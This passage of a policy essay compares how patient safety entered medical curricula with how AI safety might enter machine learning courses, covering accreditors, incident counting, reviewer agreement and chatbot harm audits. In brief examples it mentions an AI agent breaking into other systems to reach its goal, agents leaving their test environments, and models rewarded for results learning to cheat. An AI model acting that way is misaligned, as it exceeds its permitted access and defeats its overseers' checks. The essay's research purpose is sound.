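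Separate alignment courses, however, multiplied just after the two texts appeared. *About This Course*, the introduction to a winter 2024 alignment course, describes it as the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university, as far as its teacher knew. Three of the other four had started within the previous six months. One was probably Elad Hazan's seminar at Princeton, which his *Teaching* page dates to autumn 2023.

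This timing fits the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction-risk statement of May 2023, but it fits the releases of ChatGPT, in November 2022, and GPT-4, a week before the pause letter, equally well. A professor planning an autumn course that spring would have encountered all four within about six months. *About This Course* explains that AI capabilities are progressing rapidly and that researchers must ask what happens if they succeed. Barak similarly wrote about the profound changes AI may bring. Tan and colleagues refer to the spread of generative AI into everyday work and to present failures such as false answers. None of them gives the letter or the statement as a reason.

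None of the three documents appears on the reading lists either. Harvard's listed readings were technical papers, forecasts and posts by researchers. The absence of the pause letter and the statement is weak evidence that they had no effect on teaching. The statement is only 22 words long, and a teacher who found it alarming would still assign something else. The absence of the *International AI Safety Report* is more informative, because teachers do assign long reviews of evidence, and its first edition had been out for just over seven months when the Harvard course began. However, several weeks of that course had no published reading list. Stanford's 2024 course came too early for the report, and many of its readings were still undecided.

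### Students, funders and laboratories

There is clearer evidence for other causes. The Harvard course attracted 274 expressions of interest, about four for each student who took it. Students at MIT organise their own reading group, and MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) lists eight weeks of topics with no work outside the meetings. Two of Barak's students explain why they took the course in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, by Jay, Natalia and Atticus. Both were interested in AI safety before the first lecture. Jay already helped to run Harvard's AI safety student group and wanted to learn from Barak, and Natalia had read a book on alignment over the summer.

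Outside funding has also helped. *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023) reports that a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, supported a Princeton philosophy seminar on existential risk in autumn 2023. Under Rinberg's account of the Harvard course, a grantmaker invited teachers at other universities to run their own versions and said they might get help with administrative costs. Neither example is a required machine learning course, but a department is more likely to try something new if someone else pays for part of it.

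AI laboratories supply teachers and speakers. Barak works at both Harvard and OpenAI, and discloses this conflict of interest to students on the course page. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (boazbarak, 2025), Barak wrote that speakers from OpenAI were easier to get. An OpenAI employee spoke on content policies and the company's chief economist spoke on economic effects, although researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two independent organisations also spoke. A reader of Rinberg's account worried that such a course would dismiss the danger of AI systems that improve themselves, which OpenAI wants to build. The Harvard course spent a full week on that subject, but the worry is still reasonable because a laboratory's employees may choose to teach different problems than an outside critic would.

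These causes do not rule out an indirect effect. Some students may have first heard of AI safety through the pause letter, and the extinction-risk statement may have made it easier for a professor to propose an alignment course without seeming eccentric, which is the effect the Center for AI Safety wanted. The closest match to these documents in subject and date is a lecture at UT Austin in autumn 2023 called "AI Alignment and Existential Threats", one week of a broader course that also covered bias and jobs. But without the teachers' account of how they chose the topic, the match could be a coincidence.

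### Incidents in the classroom

The best evidence that any candidate changed teaching is for publicized incidents, though they mainly affected the content of ethics courses. Among the ethics courses whose reading lists Garrett and colleagues could see, most assigned news articles. Common examples were a Google photo app that labelled two Black people as gorillas and COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with the later records of thousands of defendants in a Florida county and found that, among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk.

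ProPublica's COMPAS analysis was closer to the Harvard hospital study than to an ordinary news story, because it had records, a denominator and a comparison group. Computer scientists then argued for years over which definition of fairness the software had violated, and some of those definitions are now suitable for homework. Teachers used the photo app case even though it came with no error rate, so a vivid case is apparently enough for an ethics reading list. The COMPAS analysis also gave teachers of technical courses something to calculate, which may have helped bring fairness into those courses, but Garrett and colleagues did not test this.

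The electives have taken up more recent harms quickly. In November 2025, three months after the Raine family sued OpenAI, the Harvard schedule included a session on emotional reliance and persuasion. One group of students investigated "AI psychosis" for its final project, and other researchers suggested a project on measuring AI scams. An elective can respond this fast because one professor decides its content. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened after the spring courses described above, so their syllabuses could not have covered it.

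A researcher could test all four candidates directly without much expense. Universities keep their old course catalogues, so the researcher could compare what machine learning students had to take in 2022 and in 2026, then ask the committees that changed a requirement why they did it. Muzny and colleagues rerun their software about once a semester, which should show when AI degrees change in future, but they began too late to record what departments required before the pause letter.

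## How did patient safety enter medical courses, and does machine learning have such a route?

*To Err Is Human* changed American politics in days and research budgets in about two years, but medical schools took much longer. *Patient safety education at U.S. and Canadian medical schools* (Alper, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2009) found that only 25% of the schools that answered its survey had a patient safety curriculum in 2006, seven years after *To Err Is Human*.

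### From the news to the research budget

*The Kaiser/Harvard Health News Index* (1999) reports a December 1999 survey of 1,515 American adults about the month's news. *To Err Is Human* was the most closely followed health policy story of the year, although more people had followed the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 (73% against 51%). Many people misunderstood the report's recommendations. While 32% knew that it recommended a government centre to prevent errors, just as many thought it recommended tougher malpractice laws.

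The government acted on both. On 7 December the White House (1999) announced that more than 300 private health plans covering federal employees would have to start patient safety programmes. The following February, its *Clinton-Gore Administration Announces New Actions to Improve Patient Safety* (2000) set out a plan to require the more than 6,000 hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, to run programmes to reduce errors. The administration also requested $20 million for research and a new safety centre.

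From 2001, Congress gave patient safety research $50 million a year, according to *Five Years After To Err Is Human* (Leape and Berwick, 2005). This was less than 0.2% of the National Institutes of Health budget, but Leape and Berwick credit it with drawing hundreds of new researchers into the field. Although both men had served on the Institute of Medicine committee that wrote *To Err Is Human*, counts of articles and grants support their claim.

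| Measure | Five years before the report | Five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Patient safety articles per 100,000 articles in MEDLINE, an index of medical journals | 59 | 164 |
| Original research on patient safety per 100,000 articles | 24 | 41 |
| Patient safety grants per 100,000 federal biomedical grants | 5 | 141 |

The number of articles on patient safety was already growing by 3% a quarter before *To Err Is Human* came out. The rate of publication jumped by a further 64% as soon as it did, which is hard to explain without the report. But many of the new articles were commentary, and original research at first fell below its earlier trend. The most common subject changed from malpractice to organisational culture, in line with the Institute's argument about systems.

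Grants had also been increasing before 1999, but did not depart from that trend until the 2001 fiscal year, when the rate rose by 569%. The timing suggests that publicity led to the articles, while the grants came from Congress's money. Neither comparison rules out other causes, such as a British government report on medical error in June 2000. In 2004 Congress redirected nearly all of the money to information technology, and Leape and Berwick complained that this left too little for new researchers who studied anything else.

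### What the accreditors did

American doctors train first in medical school and then in a residency, several years of supervised work in a hospital. Each stage has its own accreditor, and one responded to the report much faster than the other.

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which oversees residencies, introduced six general competencies for residents in February 1999, nine months before *To Err Is Human*. They included no required content on patient safety. *Impact of Patient Safety Mandates on Medical Education in the United States* (Kane, Brannen and Kern, 2008) reviewed the requirements of eight specialties and found that all of them covered patient safety by July 2007. Residents had to work in teams "to enhance patient safety", and programmes had to observe limits on working hours that the ACGME had introduced in 2003. But the ACGME let each programme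 decide what to teach.

Later rules were more demanding. Augusta University's *What are the ACGME Requirements for Patient Safety & Quality Improvement* quotes one that requires programmes to provide "formal educational activities" on patient safety. Between 2012 and 2025 the ACGME also sent visitors to the hospitals where residents train, partly to see how the hospitals handled it.

Medical schools need the approval of the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME). *Unmet Needs* (2010), a report by the patient safety think tank the Lucian Leape Institute, describes what happens without it. A school cannot receive federal grants for medical education or take part in federal loan programmes. Its students cannot take the national licensing exam or enter an accredited residency, and most states will not license them. The LCME's standards named eight basic sciences that schools had to teach,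 along with subjects such as medical ethics. More than ten years after *To Err Is Human*, the standards did not explicitly require patient safety, and the Institute was asking the LCME to add it.

How many schools taught the subject anyway depends heavily on the question.

| Date | Source of the data | What counted | Share of schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 83 directors of students' hospital training in internal medicine | A patient safety curriculum | 25% |
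| 2007–08 | Course database covering 125 US schools | Patient safety listed in a required or elective course | 10.4% |
| 2007–08 | LCME survey of 126 schools | Patient safety included in at least one required course | Two-thirds |
| 2012 | 99 directors of students' hospital training in internal medicine | A patient safety curriculum | 45.6% |

The LCME's result, reported in American Medical News (2010), would count a school that gave one lecture on patient safety. The database result from Kane and colleagues could miss a school that taught safety under another name. The 2006 and 2012 surveys are the best guide to change because people in the same job answered a similar question in both. Jain, Aiyer and colleagues ran the 2012 survey. Their paper, *A national assessment on patient safety curricula in undergraduate medical education* (2020), reports that more than half of the schools still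 had no patient safety curriculum thirteen years after *To Err Is Human*.

Teachers at both stages of training knew about the same death toll. The residency accreditor wrote safety into its rules within eight years, but the medical school accreditor had not done so after ten. This supports the view that politicians and funders responded to the number, whereas required teaching depended on bodies with power over the schools. The comparison is imperfect because residents treat patients, so their accreditor had a more urgent reason to act. A rule also shows only what programmes must offer, which may differ from what residents learn.

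### How much of this was already under way?

Some work on patient safety certainly predated *To Err Is Human*. *Medical Mistakes Study Old News at Harvard* (Kaplan, 1999) reported that the findings hardly surprised health officials there. Clinton had appointed a commission on health care quality in 1997, and the White House traces the task force that responded to the report to that commission's work. Anesthesiologists had started much earlier. *The impact of “To Err Is Human” on patient safety in anesthesiology* traces their safety research to a 1978 study and describes the Institute of Medicine's report as a summary of decades of work that most of medicine had ignored.

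Bates and Singh write in *Two Decades Since To Err Is Human* that many leaders of major health care organisations did not treat safety as a priority before 1999. *What practices will most improve safety* credits *To Err Is Human* with turning a growing professional awareness into public concern, at a speed unprecedented in the field.

Textbooks show the report's influence on teaching most directly. Kane and colleagues looked at the latest editions of 28 medical textbooks and found material on patient safety in 15, of which 11 cited *To Err Is Human*. A citation does not prove that the author would otherwise have left the subject out, and every anesthesia textbook in the sample covered safety, as one would expect from that specialty's history. Still, the citations connect the report to teaching material, and nobody has shown a similar connection for the pause letter or the extinction-risk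 statement.

Patient safety also entered medical courses in Japan, but by a different route. *Patient safety education at Japanese medical schools* (Maeda, Kamishiraki and Starkey, 2012) reports that two serious medical accidents in 1999 drew attention to the problem there. In 2008 the education ministry included patient safety in the core medical curriculum. Incidents can therefore partly take the place of a national estimate in drawing attention to a problem, but in Japan, too, changing the curriculum took years and a body with authority over what schools teach.

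### Guidelines and accreditors in computing

The closest thing to a national computing curriculum is a set of guidelines that three professional societies publish about once a decade. The latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), sets out 270 hours of classroom teaching that every computer science graduate should receive. Twelve of those hours are on AI, with four on machine learning, three on AI's applications and effects on society, and five on search, ways of representing knowledge, and basic issues.

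The guidelines' AI chapter, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Eaton, Dodds and colleagues, 2024), lists biased data, privacy, human oversight and the shortcomings of large language models among the core topics. The nearest goal to AI safety is for students to describe how generative models fail and how this could affect their use. No topic is called safety or alignment, even though Peter Norvig, who signed the extinction-risk statement, was on the committee that wrote the chapter. The committee had probably settled most of the content before the statement appeared.

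Eaton and colleagues propose that teachers discuss ethics alongside the methods, not in a separate class. For example, a student might use a decision tree to plan land use and then assess the social and environmental consequences. Their model machine learning course has 44 hours, including four on applications and social effects that are spread throughout the course. Under the guidelines, a teacher could spend those four hours on testing a model for dangerous behaviour or leave that subject out entirely.

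Departments are also free to ignore the guidelines. Kumar and colleagues expect every curriculum to include the 270 hours but cannot enforce this, and they describe their suggested courses as "not prescriptive". *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* describes the series as in use worldwide, but Muzny and colleagues found no record of a university applying the guidelines as a whole. Both can be right, since a department can borrow only a few topics. If the societies keep to their usual pace, the next full edition will appear in about 2033.

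ABET accredits engineering and computing degrees and can impose requirements on them. Its general criteria for computing require degrees to cover secure computing and the effects of computing on society, and students must learn to make judgements based on legal and ethical principles. The criteria do not mention AI safety, and a computing department could satisfy ABET with a security course and an ethics course that barely touch on machine learning. ABET asks more of engineering degrees, whose students must learn to account for public health, safety and welfare in their designs.

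A computer science department could also do without ABET accreditation, which is voluntary. Some leading departments, including Stanford's and Carnegie Mellon's, have long managed without it, and their graduates can still find jobs and enter doctoral programmes. A medical school that lost its accreditation could not produce practising doctors.

Most people who build machine learning systems need no licence either. A professional licensing exam for American software engineers began in 2013, but the council that ran it dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the licence, so few engineers had a reason to sit the exam, and universities had no reason to prepare students for it.

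### Other ways to influence a course

Research funders have a little of the power of medical accreditors. A 2007 US law requires universities seeking National Science Foundation grants to train the students supported by those grants in responsible research. The Foundation could similarly require safety training as a condition of its AI grants, although this would reach only the students it funds.

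Funders can also increase the number of people able to teach the subject. In the survey by Jain and colleagues, 65% of respondents blamed a lack of trained faculty for the slow spread of patient safety teaching. In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, the Foundation invited proposals for a $20 million programme on safe machine learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. By comparison, patient safety researchers had received $50 million a year.

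Employers may influence students more than any accreditor does. Computer science students spend many hours practising programming puzzles because technology companies use them in interviews. If these companies asked applicants to design a test for harmful behaviour in a model, students would probably demand courses on it. This is a guess, as there seems to be no good evidence of how often employers ask about safety. Employers would also choose which kinds of safety to ask about, and might prefer those that cause the least trouble for their own products.

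Textbooks could bring AI safety into many departments at once. The 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's standard AI text, published three years before the extinction-risk statement, has a chapter on the philosophy, ethics and safety of AI. It is the second-to-last chapter, however, so a teacher who runs short of time can easily skip it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published a textbook on AI safety in 2024, but a separate book is mainly useful for separate courses on the subject.

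Laws on AI competence have so far been aimed at company staff and schoolchildren rather than machine learning students. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has required companies that supply or use AI to make sure their staff understand it well enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments to encourage such knowledge. A company could meet even the original requirement by running a short in-house course. Muzny and colleagues note that American states are writing rules on AI literacy for schools, which will affect children long before they affect machine learning degrees.

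Academic conferences are the closest thing machine learning has to a gatekeeper, because researchers need to publish at them to build a career. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their work, including possible harms. Some authors wrote carefully about misuse, while others wrote a line or two saying that their work was theoretical. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist that covers negative effects among many other things.

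The episode shows that a conference can make thousands of researchers address a question within a year, which no medical accreditor managed. It does not show that the researchers learned much, since a conference can require a statement from people who have had no training in how to write one. Nobody seems to have tested whether those who wrote the statements later taught differently.

### Does machine learning need an accreditor?

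A pessimist would conclude that no document could do for AI safety what the 1999 report did for patient safety. The LCME could change what about 126 medical schools have to teach by rewriting one standard, whereas a campaigner in computing would have to persuade hundreds of departments one by one, and sceptical departments could refuse indefinitely without penalty.

But medical schools had not waited for their accreditor. The share with a patient safety curriculum had nearly doubled by 2012, although in 2010 the LCME still had no explicit requirement. A rough calculation shows how fast the change was. The share of schools without a curriculum fell from 75% to 54.4% in six years:

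(54.4 / 75)<sup>1/6</sup> ≈ 0.95

About 5% of the schools without a safety curriculum therefore added one each year. If computing departments started with none and added them at the same rate, half would have one after about 13 years. That is slow but far from impossible, though the schools that responded in 2012 may not have been typical.

Machine learning departments may also be able to change their teaching faster than medical schools. One professor can start an elective, as at Harvard, or replace two lectures in an existing course without asking an outside body. Muzny and colleagues write that a new AI degree takes one to two years to approve, while a specialisation within an existing degree may face fewer obstacles. They found 62 AI majors in January 2026 and 73 in April. More than a third of those they analysed require an ethics course, though no accreditor asked for one.

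Professors who are free to add a subject quickly are also free to drop it. A safety lecture that depends on one professor may disappear when that professor leaves, whereas a subject in an accreditor's standards stays in the course when staff change. Leaving the choice to individual professors is therefore likely to produce good electives quickly, but safety is likely to take longer to become a required subject.

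A rule would not remove every obstacle. When Jain and colleagues asked what stood in the way of patient safety teaching, 78% of respondents said that teachers lacked the time, and 38% named the lack of a mandate from the dean's office. An accreditor can force a department to make time for a subject, but it cannot supply someone able to teach it. It may also be slow to use its power, as the LCME was.

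## What would a document need in order to change machine learning courses?

No accreditor would back a new document about AI, so it would have to convince the professors who decide what their departments require, including those who think the danger is close to zero. It would need a defined harm, a random sample from a known population at risk, a way to test whether AI caused the harm, reviewers who agree on which cases were preventable, and an estimate given as a range. It would also need an independent issuer with access to company data, and remedies that can be taught. Most of these are harder to get for AI than they were for hospitals.

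### What to count, and among whom

A definition has to be precise enough that two people counting separately reach about the same number. Mengesha and colleagues suggest counting how many events of a given kind happen in a given period among a group with a given exposure to AI. Their own test shows why the event must be clearly defined. When they used software to count self-harm cases in the AI Incident Database, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, neither of which described 10,000 injuries. One was a summary of OpenAI's statement about users with signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was a review of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

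For chatbots, a definition as strict as the Harvard team's might count only a suicide attempt or hospital admission within 30 days of a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged the user's delusion or plan. These injuries would be hard to count because they usually happen after the user has closed the app and so don't appear in the company's logs.

The population at risk is also hard to establish, because only the companies know how many people use their systems and for what. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called this the "use case information gap" in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024). Many companies let researchers test products for harmful uses but told them nothing about how people actually used those products. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some usage figures, on terms they chose.

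A researcher must also decide whether to count conversations or people. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that advised the Raine family's lawyers, points out that some patterns emerge only over many sessions. Adam Raine began by using ChatGPT for homework. A sample of single conversations could easily have caught only the homework, whereas following users for a year would show how their use changed.

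The sample should be random, so that people who had no trouble are as likely to be included as people who complain. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, some from relatives or friends of the person affected. Such reports can show how a delusion develops, but not how common delusions are, because the 185 cases could come from 10,000 vulnerable users or 100 million.

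### Did AI cause the harm, and could an engineer have prevented it?

Reviewers need to fix their standard of proof before they start. De Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues (2008) compared eight hospital studies in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*. Six of the studies rated causation on a six-point scale. Four of those counted events that scored 4 or more, the same threshold the New York team used, and found adverse events in 3.2% to 10.8% of patients. The other two accepted a score of 2 and found 12.9% and 16.6%. The studies covered different countries and years, so the lower threshold may not explain the whole gap, but a critic would ask about it.

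For a machine learning course, whether a harm was preventable matters even more than whether AI caused it. A professor has reason to teach about a harm only if a different choice in data, training, evaluation or release would have prevented it.

| Choice | What a reviewer would ask | A harm that a different choice might have averted |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Did the model need the examples that made this output possible? | A fake nude picture of a real person |
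| Training | Did the training reward this behaviour? | An agent breaking into other systems to reach its goal |
| Evaluation | Could the developer have run a test that revealed the failure? | A chatbot giving safe replies at first and dangerous ones after weeks of conversation |
| Release | Would a limit on users or uses have been enough? | A companion chatbot holding open-ended conversations with a child in crisis |

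Some terrible harms may fail this test. If an outdated database entry led to the strike on the school in Minab, the lesson belongs mainly in military training, though it belongs partly in a machine learning course if the software concealed how old the entry was.

Sox and Woloshin complained in *How many deaths are due to medical error* that the studies behind the 1999 report never defined a preventable adverse event. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, show why this matters. They asked a Dutch hospital's review committee to judge 50 dead patients' records a second time without seeing its earlier verdicts. On whether an adverse event had occurred, the committee repeated its verdict in 41 of the 50 cases, or 82%. Chance alone would have produced agreement in half of them. A standard measure called kappa gives the agreement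 beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (82% − 50%) / (100% − 50%) = 0.64

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was only 0.32 on whether the events had been preventable. It fell to 0.03 when a different doctor presented the case the second time, although that figure is based on just eleven events. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* found similarly low reliability in both countries, about 0.2 to 0.3. But a Canadian team in the review by de Vries and colleagues reached 0.69 on preventability, better than its 0.45 on causation. Reviewers can therefore agree, and Klein and colleagues suspect that their own committee failed to because it lacked a clear definition.

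A document about AI should report kappa as well as raw agreement, particularly for rare harms. For 93.5% of the reports, the coders in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* agreed on whether the user had harmed someone else, but kappa was only 0.27. If nearly every answer is "no", two coders will agree most of the time even if they never pick out the same "yes". The coders agreed perfectly on deaths by suicide, which leave little to interpret.

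AI investigators have one advantage over physicians, who can only imagine how a patient would have fared with better care. Investigators can replay the conversation that led to a harmful reply, both with the model that gave it and with a version trained differently. If the original repeats the harmful reply in 40 of 100 runs and the new version gives it in two, that is good evidence that the training mattered, though the user might have come to harm anyway. This method works only if the developer has kept the old model and the conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators.

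### A range, an issuer and remedies

The Institute of Medicine's range of 44,000 to 98,000 gave the results of two studies and left out the uncertainty within each. A better range would show how much the total changes when researchers use a different threshold for causation or different reviewers. Mengesha and colleagues also say that analysts should give no number if the plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100. When they applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not even tell whether the harm was growing faster than people's exposure to it. A document that followed this rule would get less publicity, but nobody could accuse its writers of making up a number.

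The issuer should have no stake in the size of the number, but it also needs access to the conversations. The people who have that access work for the companies, and outsiders usually need a company's consent to get it. A researcher who depends on that consent may hesitate to publish an unflattering result.

The document should estimate what share of the harm each remedy would have prevented. The Institute of Medicine committee did this for medication. It cited a study of 10,070 drug orders, 530 of which contained errors. If physicians had typed their orders into a computer that checked them, the hospital could have avoided 84% of the missing-dose errors and 60% of the preventable injuries. There were only five preventable injuries, so the 60% means three, but a hospital director could see from the finding what to buy.

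A machine learning instructor needs a technique that students can try. For example, a class could train two copies of a small open model on different sets of human ratings, one of which favours replies that agree with the user. The students would measure how often each copy endorses a user's false belief. They would practise ordinary machine learning and see their choice of ratings produce a harmful behaviour. If a study of real injuries had traced a third of them to that behaviour, the instructor would also have a reason to spend a week on the exercise.

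### A hypothetical study

Suppose a national academy tries to repeat the Harvard study with chatbot conversations instead of hospital records. Nobody has measured how often conversations lead to serious harm, so the rate of 1 in 100,000 below is an assumption.

| | Hospital records | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of events | 3.7% | 1 in 100,000 (assumed) |
| Events expected in a sample of 30,000 | 1,110 | 0.3 |
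| Sample needed for 100 events | about 2,700 | 10 million |

With 0.3 events expected, there is a 74% chance that the researchers would find none. By the statistical "rule of three", when a sample of *n* contains no events, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Finding none would therefore tell the researchers little, because 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, is still ten times the assumed rate.

A harm this rare could still happen many times. If we also assume that people have 100 million conversations a day with chatbots, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 1,000 serious harms a day, or 365,000 a year. A sample of 10 million conversations would contain about 100 such harms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

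Nobody could read 10 million conversations, but with two-stage screening, people would read only those flagged by a language model. In New York, physicians likewise read only the records that nurses and analysts had flagged. Hospitals still use this method. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a 2025 review, covers 552,623 records from 932 hospitals.

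Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, give an idea of how well one can do it. Their model looked for signs of suicide risk or self-harm in conversations with a mental health chatbot. Against the verdicts of clinicians, it wrongly flagged 5 of 594 conversations, or 0.84%. At that rate, a sample of 10 million would produce about 84,000 false alarms along with the 100 real cases. If two clinicians spent ten minutes on each and earned $100 an hour (more assumptions), the reading would cost:

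84,000 × 2 × 1/6 hour × $100 = $2.8 million

That is less than the Harvard study cost, so the price is no obstacle, even after adding the cost of running the model.

Missed cases are a harder problem. The model caught all six risky conversations that clinicians found in a random sample, but with only six, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. One way to estimate the number missed is to build two screening models separately. Suppose the first finds 80 real cases and the second finds 60, including 48 of the first model's 80. The second model found 60% of the first's cases, so it probably found about 60% of all cases, which puts the total at about 100. Together the models found 92, so about eight are missing. The estimate is too low if both models overlook the same kind of case. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours,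 which the chatbot's separate safety filter did not recognise.

Even a perfect search of the logs would not show what happened to the user afterwards. A case-control study avoids this by starting with the injury. Researchers might take 500 people in hospital with a first episode of psychosis (the cases) and 500 similar people without one (the controls), and compare their earlier use of chatbots. In this invented example, 150 of the cases and 100 of the controls had used one for more than an hour a day:

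odds ratio = (150/350) / (100/400) ≈ 1.7

If chatbots were the only reason for the difference, about 62 of the 500 cases would not have happened without heavy use. In a country with 100,000 such admissions a year, the same share would be about 12,500. The design needs only 1,000 people, and researchers don't need a company's permission if they ask the patients about their use.

But people who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot because they feel frightened or alone, so the researchers would have to count only use from before the first symptoms and choose controls with similar medical histories. The Institute of Medicine committee cited a drug study that used careful matching. It compared patients injured by a drug with others who had the same diagnosis, age, sex, severity of illness and year of admission, and found that the injured patients had 1.88 times the risk of death. McDonald and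 his colleagues said the New York data lacked this sort of comparison group.

An engineer could not learn what to change from a case-control study alone. The researchers could also ask the 150 heavy users among the cases to share their conversations, and have reviewers judge which harmful replies a different choice in training or testing would have prevented. Together, the study and the review would provide a national estimate and material for a lecture.

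### How close existing work comes

The audit by Stamatis and colleagues comes closest to the first half of such a study. They randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. After the software screened them, psychologists confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that Ash's safety filter had missed. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in all but three of these, which were all about self-harm. The psychologists agreed with each other 97% of the time.

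Four of the six researchers worked for Ash's maker, and all the users had agreed to share their data. The audit measured missing crisis resources rather than injury, and one of the three users who got none wrote afterwards that the urge to cut had gone away after talking to the chatbot. The researchers found no failures in a random sample of 600 conversations and conclude that at most 0.5% of all conversations fail in this way. But only six of the 600 were about suicide or self-harm, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46% in such conversations.

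Other researchers have proposed ways to get the data. The Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to build a shared system like the US drug regulator's Sentinel, in which hospitals and insurers keep their records and researchers who send in questions receive only the answers. At the same time, it wants researchers to collect conversations that users donate, which would not depend on the companies' cooperation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) calls on companies to share anonymised cases of harm with independent researchers and health authorities. It also asks for borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, which would supply near misses.

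Other work concerns independent investigation. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that government bodies had investigated 220 recorded cases of AI harm, the media 77 and AI companies 72. The EU AI Act makes companies investigate their own serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find. The Future Society, a nonprofit, has called for a national incident database in the United States (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). It has since proposed a system that would work across borders (*The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, 2026). In November 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review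 board*, 2026).

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to control AI agents, considers which outsiders could gain access to AI companies. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can issue an alert about a dangerous model, but only the European Commission can compel a company to give access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories, with the same access as employees and the right to publish. The right to publish would remove the main weakness of current partnerships, which is that the company can withdraw its cooperation.

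| Study or proposal | What it supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of Ash | Random sample, measured agreement, a range | Independence, other products, injuries |
| Shared query system | Population at risk, independent researchers | Companies' consent, what happened to users |
| Donated conversations | Full transcripts over months | A random sample |
| Incident database or review board | At best, the cause and preventability of single cases | A rate |
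| Evaluators inside laboratories | Access and the right to publish | A mandate to study harm to users |

The academies have not filled the gap. The National Academy of Medicine, as the Institute of Medicine has been called since 2015, brought experts together in January 2026 for a public event, *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. Such an event can inform people, but it doesn't produce measurements. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' committee deliberately did not seek consensus in *AI and Mental Health Care*. That is a fair way to present a dispute, but the 1999 committee was influential partly because its nineteen members agreed on a number and a list of demands. The strongest case for a new study comes from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026), which found little evidence that any design feature of chatbots causes emotional harm across the population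 and named obstacles to learning more as a separate policy concern.

### Objections to seeking a number

Counting harms gives the most weight to the most frequent ones. If chatbot injuries had a national estimate and loss of control had none, a department might spend all its safety lectures on chatbots. Shojania and Dixon-Woods described a similar problem in medicine, arguing that inflated death tolls drew attention away from harms that seldom kill, such as pressure ulcers. The document could limit this effect by reporting a separate rate for near misses, such as the number of times an AI agent left its test environment per 1,000 tests. Some lessons also apply to both kinds of harm, since a student who has seen a model learn to flatter users because it was rewarded for agreement will understand how one rewarded for results can learn to cheat. But this would not satisfy someone who thinks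 extinction matters far more than anything a researcher can count, and that person would be right to expect a count to shift some attention away from it.

A document meant to change teaching can count harms without subtracting benefits, just as the 1999 committee did not subtract the lives that hospitals save. Some will object that such a count is incomplete. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis must subtract the harm that AI prevents, and Stamatis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6.9% of people with mental health disorders worldwide get effective treatment. The net effect is the right measure for a government deciding whether to ban chatbots. But a professor is deciding what to teach, and students can learn to remove a preventable harm while keeping most of the benefit.

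Remedies also have drawbacks. When Stamatis and colleagues put suicide-related questions to several models, Ash gave a direct answer to the least risky ones only about 5% of the time, while GPT-5 always answered them. A model that deflects a student's harmless question about suicide statistics has become less useful, and the document should report this loss of usefulness alongside the injuries avoided.

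The number could also be inflated by the way researchers produce it, even if nobody intends this. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) calculated that when three reviewers decide each case by majority, they can overstate the rate of preventable deaths by 50–100%. There are statistical corrections. Take the earlier example in which 3% of deaths are preventable and a reviewer who errs in 5% of cases reports 7.7%:

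corrected rate = (7.7% − 5%) / (100% − 5% − 5%) = 3%

The correction depends on knowing how often reviewers err. If the researchers assumed a 6% error rate, they would get 1.9% instead. They should therefore have many reviewers read the same few hundred cases and publish the results so that critics can redo the calculation. Campaigners will probably still quote the top of the range, as journalists did with 98,000.

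Speed is a more serious difficulty. The Harvard team published its results seven years after the patients left hospital. A developer could dismiss a chatbot finding half that old by saying newer models had fixed the problem. Automated screening would help, because the researchers could repeat it every year. Teachers could also keep using an old finding, as they still do with COMPAS, if engineers still make the mistake behind it.

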